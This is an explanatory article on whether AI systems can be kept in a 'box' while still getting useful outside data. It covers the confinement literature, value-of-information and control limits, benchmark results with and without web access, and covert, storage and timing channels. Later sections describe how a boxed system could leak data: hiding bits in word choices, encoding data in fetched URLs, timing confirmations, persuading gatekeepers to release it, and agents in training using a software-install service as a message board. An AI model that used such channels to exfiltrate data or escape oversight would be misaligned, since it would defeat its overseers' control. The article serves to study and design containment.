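# Can AI systems be contained if they need outside data to be useful?

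## What does it mean to keep an AI system in a box?

AI boxing, also known as AI confinement or containment, means running an AI system in a closed environment where information enters and leaves only through channels its operators have chosen. Writers on the future of technology proposed it as a safety measure for machines far more capable than people. Developers now use weaker forms of it every day when they train and test AI models and when they let models run programs.

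Suppose a factory casts aluminium engine parts, and since the spring one part in nine has come out cracked. The engineers cannot find the cause, so they install a capable AI model on a computer in a locked room, with no network cable or wireless card, and ask it what is wrong. The model cannot harm the plant yet, but it cannot help either, because it has no information about the plant. So an engineer copies six months of furnace temperatures, maintenance records and supplier invoices onto a drive and carries it in. The model works through them and puts a page of advice on the screen: the cracks began when a new supplier's alloy arrived, and the furnace should run twelve degrees cooler. The engineer reads the page and decides whether to lower the temperature.

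The sealed computer is a *box*, an arrangement that cuts an AI system off from the world except through *channels* its operators have chosen. A channel is any path by which information enters or leaves the box. Here the drive is an input channel and the screen is an output channel. The engineer is the *gatekeeper*, the person who reads a boxed system's output and decides what to do with it. The model is an *oracle* because it acts on the factory only by answering questions. An oracle doesn't have to be boxed, since it could answer questions while reading the open internet. Nor does every boxed system answer questions; one could spend its time running a simulated factory. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that writers often assume an oracle is in a box, and that some treat the two ideas as one.

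### What a box is meant to protect against

People isolate software for ordinary reasons, such as bugs, viruses and trade secrets. The proposal to box AI responds to a more specific worry, that a capable system may be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system. But Armstrong (2013) explained in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that intelligence implies the ability to achieve goals, so a system far more intelligent than people would be far better than people at achieving its goals, including flawed ones. A box would let people consult such a system without having to trust it. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry on a discussion site for researchers in the field, the box has to keep the system from acting on the world and from talking its keepers into letting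 it out.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways to control an AI system. In the wording of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, *capability control* restricts what the system can do, and *motivation selection* tries to restrict what it wants to do. John Danaher's summary of the book for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, lists boxing as one of four kinds of capability control. The others are incentive design (arranging matters so that the system does better by cooperating), stunting (deliberately limiting its abilities or knowledge) and tripwires (tests that shut it down at a sign of danger). In the factory, leaving out the network cable is capability control, while training the model to aim only at a correct diagnosis would be motivation selection.

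A box is easier to check than a system's aims. Engineers can inspect a wall, and Armstrong preferred "dumb" physical precautions for that reason. A clever system might defeat an advanced electronic lock, but a system without limbs cannot kick down a wall. Teaching a system good behaviour through rewards is much easier than writing out a formula for it, but the result is much harder to verify. But a box does not change the system's aims. Armstrong concluded that a full solution to the problem of motivation would solve the whole problem, and that most of the possible progress lay in work on motivation.

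Armstrong's first argument for boxing a system anyway was that imperfect precautions still limit what it can do. A system with no access to machinery cannot build anything, however capable it is. He also argued that a safe oracle is an easier goal than a safe autonomous system. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous system different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. They may agree less than this suggests, because accuracy doesn't settle every choice. Recommending a fix for the cracked castings still involves a trade-off between the cost of the repair and the safety of the furnace crew, and two accurate answers can make that trade-off differently.

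### How the idea developed

The technical problem predates most of this debate. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. A program that does its job badly produces wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson gave a sufficient rule, total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. He called the rule "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can carry information, and he classified the channels that remain, including *covert channels*, which were never meant to carry information. Lampson's adversary is a person outside the box who wants the data, while later writers kept the structure of the problem but placed the adversary inside.

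*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) credits the engineer Eric Drexler with the argument that rules or physical confinement would let people safely examine and use the results of superhuman machines. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, thought physical confinement was "intrinsically impractical", because a mind much faster than its keepers would come up with advice that set it free. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, which human competition would then favour. In 2002 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in two private chats, with another person as the gatekeeper who decided whether to release it. He described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

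The philosopher David Chalmers described a stricter version of the idea in 2010. He used "singularity" to mean a runaway process in which intelligent systems design still more intelligent ones, and he asked whether people could let it happen inside a virtual world simulated on a computer. People would watch the systems there and judge whether they were benign before considering whether to give them access to the real world. A *leakproof singularity* is the ideal version, in which nothing leaks out of the simulation.

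Chalmers then argued that the ideal is impossible, or at least pointless. To be useful or even interesting to people, a system has to affect them in some way. At a minimum they have to observe it, and then information from the simulated world has reached them and influenced them. Information also has to be kept from getting in, because a system that learned about human psychology from conversation or human texts could work out which behaviour would lead its observers to release it. But some information will always get in, because the design of the simulated world holds clues about its designers. Today's language models fail this condition before anyone closes the box, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

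Chalmers still expected a virtual world to help in the early stages, when systems are not yet vastly beyond human ability. It would give people at least an initial period to observe the systems without handing over control, and he thought this almost certainly safer than giving the same systems bodies. *The Singularity*, his later reply to commentators, recognised Lampson's problem as an antecedent of his own. It also doubted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that people should never release a boxed AI, even one they have reason to think benign. Chalmers reasoned that somebody will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and that it is better if the first one is benign. This disagreement affects how long a box must hold. A box used as a quarantine has to hold for a limited time and let people learn about the system inside. If people never mean to open the box, it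 has to hold indefinitely while they get useful work from the system.

The literature on oracles concerns the useful work a boxed AI could do. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. A year later, Armstrong called oracles "not particularly safe" but still strictly safer than general AI systems. In his book, Bostrom recommended boxing and other capability controls only as a supplement to work on a system's aims. Turchin (2021) similarly rated confinement as a poor solution by itself, but one that could stop some dangerous systems as an additional measure. He modelled it on nuclear power plants, where safety engineers set up several levels of defence and do not rely on any single one.

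### What the word covers today

Engineers are more likely to say "sandbox" than "box". A *sandbox* is an isolated virtual computer that carries out a model's actions, so that a program the model writes or a file it deletes affects only that machine. This sense comes from computer security, but the word is now used more broadly. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, found researchers applying it to simulators, to digital twins (virtual copies of physical equipment, linked to it by data) and to supervised trials, while regulators use it for legal schemes that permit limited experiments. Singh and colleagues object that using one name for all of these makes it hard to tell what each can prove. Testing the factory's model on a digital twin of the casting line, for example, can show engineers whether it gives good advice, but not whether it would stay inside its computer.

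Singh and colleagues define an AI sandbox through eight components: the system under test, its environment, a boundary, the inputs that experimenters control, monitoring, means of intervention, the preserved record, and residual risk. Residual risk covers whatever crosses the boundary despite the controls. Under this definition, a sandbox doesn't have to be perfectly sealed, but the people who run it should record what the boundary may fail to stop.

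Sandboxes also differ in what they connect to. The strictest kind sits on a network with no outside connection, so people must load everything the model needs in advance or carry it in by hand, as the engineer did with the drive. A looser kind has an *allowlist*, a list of the only outside services the model may reach. The factory might let its model query the alloy supplier's database and nothing else. Lampson's rule was that when a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that other program must be confined too. Using an allowlist therefore means trusting every service on it, and the engineers at the factory have probably never inspected the supplier's database.

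What a box has to do also depends on the stage of a model's life. In training, the developer controls nearly everything the model receives, and the most important thing to leave the box is the trained model itself. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares write in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that models have no internet access during training, but that the computers training them are connected to the internet, in most cases through commercial cloud services.

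Testing comes closest to the quarantine that Chalmers described. Evaluators place a model in a sandbox and give it tasks, including some they would not want it to attempt anywhere else. The tasks need to resemble real work, which involves websites, colleagues and other people's software, so evaluators always have a reason to open channels to the outside or simulate them.

Once a model is on sale, customers and product designers choose most of its channels, and they tend to choose many. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Microsoft and Apple, which have promoted assistants that can see a person's email, photos and calendar, and argue that this creates far more interactions than people can effectively monitor. A company may still run the model's programs in a sandbox, but the sandbox is then one part of a product marketed for its connections. If a model behaves well in testing with few channels,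 that is weak evidence of how it will behave in use with many more.

### The dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the idea of developers keeping advanced AI in a box now seems "rather quaint". That is fair for consumer products, but less so for testing, where closed environments are routine. Their older argument does not depend on what companies do. Anybody can make an AI system harmless by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting no one near them, but such a system is "safe, but useless". If the system is instead allowed to talk to one person, Alice, in the hope that it will produce technology no human could invent, she will have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand. She then becomes the system's arms and legs just by doing the job it is there to help with, even if she is neither gullible nor disloyal. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people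 give up the safety when they let the system affect the world in order to use it.

The conclusion goes further than the example supports. Alice cannot check what she is building, but the engineer at the casting plant can run the furnace twelve degrees cooler for one shift, count the cracked parts and turn the dial back. Much of the advice people want from AI systems lies somewhere between these cases. A gatekeeper's check becomes less useful as more of an answer's value lies in things no person could have worked out, and people would most want a very capable system for such answers. The risk also depends on the channel, since a system that may only reply "yes" or "no" has less room to steer its reader than one that delivers a forty-page plan. The dilemma is therefore a matter of degree. Each channel that makes a boxed system more useful also lets through influence that nobody asked for, and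 whether some arrangement gives enough of the benefit at an acceptable risk remains an open question.

Three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the walls hold, which for the factory means whether the model could reach the plant's control system by a path the engineers did not choose. The second is what the permitted channels carry, which matters even if the walls are perfect. The maintenance records might contain text that alters the model's behaviour, and the page of advice might do more than report a diagnosis. The third is how people respond to the output, even when every answer is honest and correct. If the engineers take the advice each week, they will gradually come to run the plant by it, and the records they carry into the locked room next spring will describe a factory that the model has helped to change.

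## Why does a useful system need information from outside?

The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine buried in concrete is "safe, but useless" mainly because nothing comes out of it. The concrete also stops anything from getting in, which they discuss less. If the engineers at the casting plant had left the screen on without bringing in the drive, the model could still have given advice, but it would have had no information about the cracked parts.

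A totally isolated system is "safe, but useless" almost by definition. A harder test of the claim is to block only the input and leave the output open. Blocking all input is difficult, because a question is an input too. An engineer who asks why one part in nine has cracked since the spring has told the model when the trouble began and how common it is. How much more information the model needs depends on the task, and information theory offers a way to measure it.

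### Eight possible faults

Suppose the cracks have one of eight equally likely causes. A model that has no information about the plant can only guess, so it is right 1 time in 8. One reliable yes-or-no fact, such as whether the cracks appear only in parts from the second furnace, could rule out four causes and make the model right 1 time in 4. A second such fact leaves two causes, and a third leaves one. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one *bit* of information when both answers are equally likely, so this diagnosis takes three bits.

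Intelligence does not improve the first of these numbers. With eight equally likely causes and no evidence, even the most capable model has only a one in eight chance of guessing correctly. Capability matters once there is evidence, since a strong model may extract all three bits from six months of furnace temperatures when a weak one extracts nothing.

General knowledge helps too, because causes are seldom equally likely. If a model knows that one cause accounts for half of cases and the other seven share the rest evenly, it can be right half the time by naming the common cause, without any records. Its uncertainty starts at about 2.4 bits instead of 3. Evidence is also less reliable than in the simple example. If the furnace test points to the wrong group of four causes one time in ten, it supplies only about 0.53 bits, and a model that started with equal odds is right 22.5% of the time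 after the test rather than 25%.

### How information limits control

The engineers want more than a diagnosis, since they also have to make the line run properly. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that applies to this part of the job. They measured disorder by *entropy*, which is roughly the average number of bits it takes to specify what state a system is in. If system X is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy is

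H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For eight equally likely faults this comes to three bits. A controller tries to lower the entropy, so that the system ends up in a few predictable states. Open-loop control acts without looking at the system, while closed-loop control, or feedback, measures the system first. Touchette and Lloyd showed that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction in entropy with feedback, and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that blind control can achieve. I(X;C) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the controller's state C carries about the system. Each bit the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind control can remove.

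In a simple example, a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't read the switch achieves nothing, because the two positions are still equally likely after a flip. A controller that reads the switch gains one bit of information. It can then flip the switch only when it is at 1, so the switch always ends at 0.

The controller would need no information if it had a reset button that sent the switch to 0 from either position, as Touchette and Lloyd point out for actions of this type. Similarly, the engineers could fix the line without a diagnosis by replacing all eight suspect components, though that would be expensive. Much useful advice also works in every case. A sealed system could tell people, without knowing anything about them, to back up their files or wash their hands.

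Other systems need a steady supply of information. Touchette and Lloyd also studied chaotic systems, in which small differences grow, and considered a controller whose available actions all let those differences keep growing. Without measurements, uncertainty about the system's state increases at each step. Feedback can hold such a system in place only if measurements provide information at least as fast as uncertainty grows. If uncertainty about a furnace's temperature doubled every hour, a controller would need at least one new bit every hour to offset that growth. Stored readings would not be enough, and for the same reason a stored copy of outside data cannot always replace live access.

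The bound covers only part of what makes a system useful. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as a prerequisite for control, but low entropy alone doesn't make a system useful, since a production line that cracks every part also has low entropy. Their longer follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, left controllers that use memory, learning and adaptation to future work, and AI models use all three. Later research partly fills this gap. According to *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), related limits on how well feedback can suppress disturbances hold for any stabilising controller that does not use information from the future, including controllers that rely on machine learning.

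### What a piece of information is worth

The number of bits in a fact doesn't show how much the fact matters to a decision. Whether the supplier's lorry is red may carry as many bits as whether the supplier's alloy is sound, but only the alloy should affect what the engineers do. Decision theorists measure this with the *value of information*, which Ronald Howard of Stanford University introduced in 1966. *The Value of Information in War* describes it as the expected economic gain from better decisions based on new information. Its example is a person deciding whether to buy an umbrella before a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain. Rain would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella has an expected loss of $50.

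The engineers face a similar choice about their next batch of alloy. Suppose the batch has a 10% chance of being bad. Using a bad batch would cost $20,000 in cracked parts, and switching to another supplier would cost $4,000 whether or not the batch is bad.

| Choice | Cost if the batch is bad (10%) | Cost if the batch is sound (90%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the batch | $20,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
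| Switch supplier | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Learn the truth first, then choose | $4,000 | $0 | $400 |

Without a test, the engineers should use the batch and accept an expected cost of $2,000. With a perfect test, they would switch only when the batch was bad, which would lower the expected cost to $400. The test result is worth the difference, $1,600, which is the most they should pay for it. If switching cost $25,000, they would use the batch whatever the test showed, so the result would be worth nothing.

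People who run a box can use this to choose its input channels, by asking which decisions a source of data might change and how much the change would be worth. The test report on the alloy is clearly worth letting in, while the engineers' private email probably isn't. The calculation measures only the benefit of opening a channel, not any harm the data might do to the system that reads it.

### What a sealed model knows, and what it lacks

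Training is an input channel too, so today's language models already hold outside information before anyone contains them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of models that search the web, shows how much training supplies. Without any tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a demanding test of web browsing, in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then collected 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on these, although people needed about as much effort for the new questions as for the old ones.

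A sealed model therefore contains plenty of information about the world up to some date and almost none after it. This matters more for some subjects, such as the price of aluminium, than for others, such as its melting point. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on facts that change, including companies' quarterly revenue, stock listings, sports results and whether a person is still alive. Outdated answers are hard to spot because they were correct when the model was trained.

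Even a model that finished training this morning would lack some facts. The plant's maintenance records are on the company's own computers and never appeared on the public web. The furnace's current temperature did not exist during training. More frequent training would help with public news, but it would not supply either of these.

Much of the work people want to hand over depends on such private or recent facts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to give their models all the data they can, because a model that can read a customer's email and use the web makes more money. They add that if one company kept its system too constrained to act, a more reckless company's AI would end up in control of the future. That forecast about competition could be wrong even if sealed models are less useful. But the incentive they describe is real, since a customer has little reason to pay for an assistant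 that cannot access the calendar it is supposed to manage.

### Scores with and without outside access

Researchers have measured the loss directly by giving the same model the same task with and without a connection. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 models on questions about fast-changing facts. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) used a more practical task, looking up entries in the official list of dangerous goods for shipping.

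Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported testing Claude Mythos Preview on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. The June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the scores for a later model.

| Task | Model | Without access | With access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing facts | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Fast-changing facts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
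| Fast-changing facts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Fast-changing facts | gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 13.9% | 34.7% |
| Fast-changing facts | Qwen3-8B (2025) | 11.8% | 16.0% |
| Dangerous-goods look-up | GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2% | 81.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |

For the stronger models, access helps most when the answer is a specific published fact. It helps much less on the exam, which depends more on reasoning and settled knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* found the same for three other models, which gained between 5.8 and 9.0 points from tools on the exam. Outside information may not account for all of even these small gains, because the tools for Mythos Preview included running code as well as searching the web, and a sealed system can run code.

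The gain also varies so much between tests that a single figure for the value of a connection would mean very little. Qwen3-8B gained only 4.2 points from search in the study by Hu and colleagues, but 27.0 points in *Retrieved but Not Read*, which left out questions that the models declined to answer. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of questions, since Hu and colleagues included a set that experts had refined until leading models consistently failed. On the dangerous-goods task, search improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by only 5.6 points and multiplied its costs by 538.

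A connection also doesn't guarantee that a model will make good use of what it finds. Hu and colleagues traced the errors of their two best systems and found that the main problem came after the search. The models often had all the evidence they needed, but conflicting pages misled them. In decision theory, free information cannot hurt an ideal decision maker, who can always ignore it. Language models are worse at ignoring it, so having the wrong documents can be worse than having none. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that six models scored an average of 26.1% without search, but 6.2% when they searched a library from which every document supporting the right answer had been removed.

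### Mathematics as an exception

Mathematics is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a sealed system is useless. Whether a mathematical statement follows from a set of axioms depends on nothing outside them, so a sealed computer could in principle find the proof. A computer can also check the proof, so nobody has to trust the system that produced it. Diagnosing a fault at a casting plant is different, because no amount of thought about casting in general will reveal which of the eight faults that plant has.

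On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to verify every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written.

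Nobody could check a proof that long by reading it, but software confirmed it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for certifying it. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof's final theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

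In a precaution especially relevant to boxing, the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them. The Lean and Mathlib communities could therefore be sure of the result without trusting Claude or Alpöge. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

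Lean verifies only that a statement follows from the axioms. People still had to check that the statement was the right one, and they still have to work out why the proof works. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had an unfinished 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems.

The proof also doesn't show that a sealed model could have found it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI, a rival company, announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. A model sealed in September would have had to rediscover that result or wait for someone to supply it. Claude also had help from Alpöge, who says in the announcement Mowshowitz quotes that he guided the work to the right starting point before Claude overtook him.

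An earlier result gives better evidence about offline work. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The attempt used about 60 sub-agents, copies of the model that each work on part of a task.

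One of the sub-agents made a decisive step without any network calls, drawing only on its memory, its instructions and files on the computer. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is a transcript of its work over three and a half hours on the night of 3 August. It first tried a different approach, which failed, and then used the same mathematical object to argue that at least half of the zeros lie on the line. Another run raised the figure to two thirds the next morning. Another copy of Claude had set the sub-agent's goal and earlier sub-agents had left it their notes, but everything it used could have been inside a box.

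A sealed system can prove that a theorem is true, but it needs to know what other people have done to tell whether the theorem is new. When the sub-agent listed the ways its result might be wrong, it put "Too strong to be new" first. The model couldn't settle that from inside the session. Other sub-agents later downloaded 54 research papers to check whether anyone had already made the same discovery.

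Mathematics may not remain the only field where a system can do useful work without outside information. In chess problems and fully specified programming tasks, too, the question contains everything that determines a correct answer. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. If he is right, a sealed system could do some of the most consequential work, since a large computer can run many AI experiments without new data from outside. The results would still have to leave the system before anyone could use them, and they could be very large, as with a proof of 17 million lines.

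## How much can a system send out through a narrow channel?

A boxed system would need a very wide output channel to send out a 17-million-line proof. The locked room at the casting plant has a narrower channel, a screen that shows a page of advice, and the engineers could narrow it further by letting the model answer only "yes" or "no". How much safer that would make them depends on how much information still gets out and whether the screen is the only way out.

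### Legitimate, storage and covert channels

Lampson identified three kinds of paths by which a program could leak a customer's data to the program's owner, and all three could exist at the plant.

A *legitimate channel* is one that people set up to carry information out. Lampson's example was the bill for running the program. The program's owner has to see the bill to get paid, so the program could hide data in the amount, for example in the pennies. At the plant, the legitimate channel is the page of advice.

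A *storage channel* is any place where the confined program can write something that someone outside can read, immediately or later. An office noticeboard works this way, since the writer and reader never need to meet. At the plant, the drive becomes a storage channel if the model can write to it and the engineer then carries it out of the room.

A *covert channel* is a path that nobody meant to carry information. A person in the shower can tell from the water pressure when somebody else in the house turns on a tap, although nobody installed the pipes to send messages. Lampson's example was the load on a shared computer. One program can alternate between heavy and light work, and a second program can detect the computer slowing down and speeding up. Other activity blurs the signal, but Lampson pointed out that if the first program has any effect on the load, a suitable code can get the message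 through reliably, though it may take a very long time.

Storage channels are fairly easy to block once engineers have found every place a program can write. Covert channels are harder to remove. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, they are typically a side effect of a computer's protective software working properly, and removing them often means giving up something useful. Gligor (1993) gives the example of memory in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a US government manual. Permanently dividing memory between programs closes the channels that come from sharing it, but it leaves some memory unused and may make the computer much slower.

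Lampson proposed letting the customer decide everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, including the amount of the bill. The operating system would enforce the decision, for instance by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. Because enforcement can be demanding, he suggested that customers who can accept some leakage use a less demanding method and only limit how much the covert channels can carry. He estimated that requiring a strict format would likewise limit the bill to "a few bits or tens of bits".

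### Counting the bits

The *capacity* of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, in bits per second or bits per use. If the channel has no noise, a sender who picks one of M possible messages sends at most log₂ M bits, which is three bits for the plant's eight possible faults.

| Output | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer a day for a year | 365 × 1 | 365 |
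| One search query of 60 characters, drawn from 64 symbols | 60 × 6 | 360 |
| A 1,000-word report of 6,000 characters, in ordinary English | 6,000 × 1 | about 6,000 |
| 6,000 characters in any order, drawn from 26 letters and a space | 6,000 × 4.75 | about 28,500 |

A year of daily answers is enough to spell out about 60 words of English. A single search query can carry almost as much.

The figure of one bit per character comes from Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. But English is predictable, and a letter the reader could have guessed adds little information. Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and supplied the right character after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. From experiments like this, he estimated that ordinary literary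 English carries roughly one bit per letter when the reader knows the preceding hundred letters.

So an ordinary report contains roughly 6,000 bits. A system that doesn't need to write normal English could send up to 28,500 bits in the same number of characters. A gatekeeper who rejects gibberish lowers that limit, but fluent English still leaves room for a hidden message. If a report has 200 places where either of two phrases would do, the choice of phrases could carry 200 bits without changing the advice. The engineer could remove most of those bits by rewording the advice before passing it on.

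### How much leakage is too much?

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for judging computer security, classed any covert channel above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepted channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, since slow channels are often built so deeply into a system's design that reducing them would cost too much. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

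These limits are less strict than they may look. At 1 bit per second, a channel carries 86,400 bits a day, as much as 14 reports of 1,000 words. Gligor found the exact limits poorly justified and argued that they should depend on what the system holds. He compared two cases:

- **Encryption keys.** A key of 64 bits stays in use for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second leaks it in less than 11 minutes, so the key is exposed for most of its life. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.
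- **Satellite images.** A collection holds 10,000 pictures of farmland, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks at most 18 pictures an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor considered that negligible, partly because the channel would have to run for so long that somebody would very probably notice.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from systems that only a fast, continuous leak can compromise. A boxed AI could belong to either group, depending on what it might send out. At 1 bit per second, a model whose files take up 100 gigabytes would need about 25,000 years to send out a copy of itself, but only a minute or two to send out a password.

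Capacity can also mislead because it is a long-run average. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a channel that takes 1 clock tick to send its first bit, with the time doubling for each bit after that. Its average rate falls towards zero, so its capacity is zero. Yet it can send a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). The paper proposes using a *small message criterion* alongside capacity, which specifies how long a message the operators will tolerate, how quickly it may arrive and how accurate it may be.

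Moskowitz and Kang also worked out what it costs to reduce capacity. In their example, a change to a database takes effect only if every user's copy of the data accepts it. A user with access to secrets can signal to another user by accepting or rejecting that user's changes. The system can blur the signal by making every user reject some changes at random, but then honest users have to keep trying. With 15 users, their formulas give these figures:

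| Chance that each user rejects a change at random | Capacity of the covert channel, in bits per attempt | Average attempts before an honest change succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

In their words, a designer who pushes this too far ends up with "a secure brick". Other channels can be slowed with much less loss. Gligor cited a method that makes a computer's clocks slightly unreliable, so that programs have trouble timing one another, and reduces performance by only 5 to 6%.

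Operators can also leave a channel open and record its use, which may deter people who fear getting caught. But Gligor noted that the sender can encrypt a message before leaking it, so operators generally cannot tell from the record what got out, and may not even be able to tell whether it was information or noise.

### Fetching is also sending

An input channel can be less safe than it sounds, because a system usually has to send out a request for the data it wants.

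OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the website the full address of the page, and that websites commonly record these addresses. An address can include extra text after the name of the site, such as a person's email address or the title of a private document. The user may never notice, since the model can load a page or an image in the background. Search queries also send text to an outside company.

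A connection opened for reading can therefore also be used for writing. Lampson's note describes a version of this problem. On some computers, nobody can change a file while a program has it open for reading, so a program with permission only to read the file can still signal to the file's owner by opening and closing it. Software services can create similar channels. In 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents in training had used a service for installing software as a message board.

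OpenAI gives two reasons why an allowlist of trusted sites is not enough. Many trusted sites automatically forward visitors to other addresses, so a request that starts at a trusted site may end somewhere else. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead lets its models load a page automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. The index has no access to users' conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain private information from a conversation. For any other address, the model has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI applies the same protection to the searches its research tool makes.

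According to Anthropic's developer documentation (*Web fetch tool*), Claude can open only web addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in search results, and not ones it composes itself. The tool also rejects any address longer than 250 characters. Willison (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had since tightened the rule so that Claude can no longer follow links inside a page it has fetched.

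The first part of Anthropic's rule greatly reduces the number of bits a model can send in one request. A model free to write 250 characters from a set of 64 symbols could send up to 1,500 bits, while one that can only choose among 16 existing links sends at most 4 bits through its choice. But the total grows with every request, and Anthropic sets no limit on the number of requests by default, though developers can set one. Anthropic warns of "residual risk" in its documentation and suggests turning the tool off where leaks are a concern.

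Both companies worry mainly about outsiders who trick a model into revealing a user's data. A misaligned model could send data out without being tricked. Limits on addresses still help in that case, because they restrict what a request can carry, regardless of who is sending the message.

If a model requests particular data, such as the invoices from a certain week, that request is an output, and the gatekeeper should treat it as one. The engineer at the plant avoided such requests by loading six months of records in advance, but this meant the model couldn't select which records it received.

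Even data that a secure system didn't request can give it a way to send information out. The computer sending the data needs confirmation that it arrived, or it might delete the only copy. Moskowitz and Kang showed that the secure system can send information out by varying how long it takes to confirm. To limit this, they designed the *pump*, a go-between that stores each incoming message and sends the confirmation itself, after a partly random delay based on the secure system's recent average response time. The sender still gets confirmation that its data is safe, and the secure system has much less control over the timing.

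### What a bit count leaves out

Limiting a channel's capacity is attractive for boxing because the limit holds however intelligent the system is. A system that can send only ten bits can choose among at most 1,024 messages. But the limit does not restrict the effects of acting on a message.

The effect of a short answer depends on the question and on what people have decided to do in response. In the alloy example, the batch had a 10% chance of being bad. A report on whether it is bad carries less than half a bit, because the engineers already expect it to be sound. But if the batch is bad and the model reports that it is sound, the engineers use it and lose $20,000. If they had asked whether the furnace was cool enough to climb inside, a wrong answer of the same length could kill someone.

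A short answer can also trigger a long plan that already exists outside the box. Suppose the engineers have two 400-page plans for rebuilding the casting line and ask the model which to use. The model answers "the second", which is one bit, and the company spends a year carrying out that plan. The model still has far less influence than if it had written the plan, because people wrote both plans and could check them before asking.

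### Answers from a short menu

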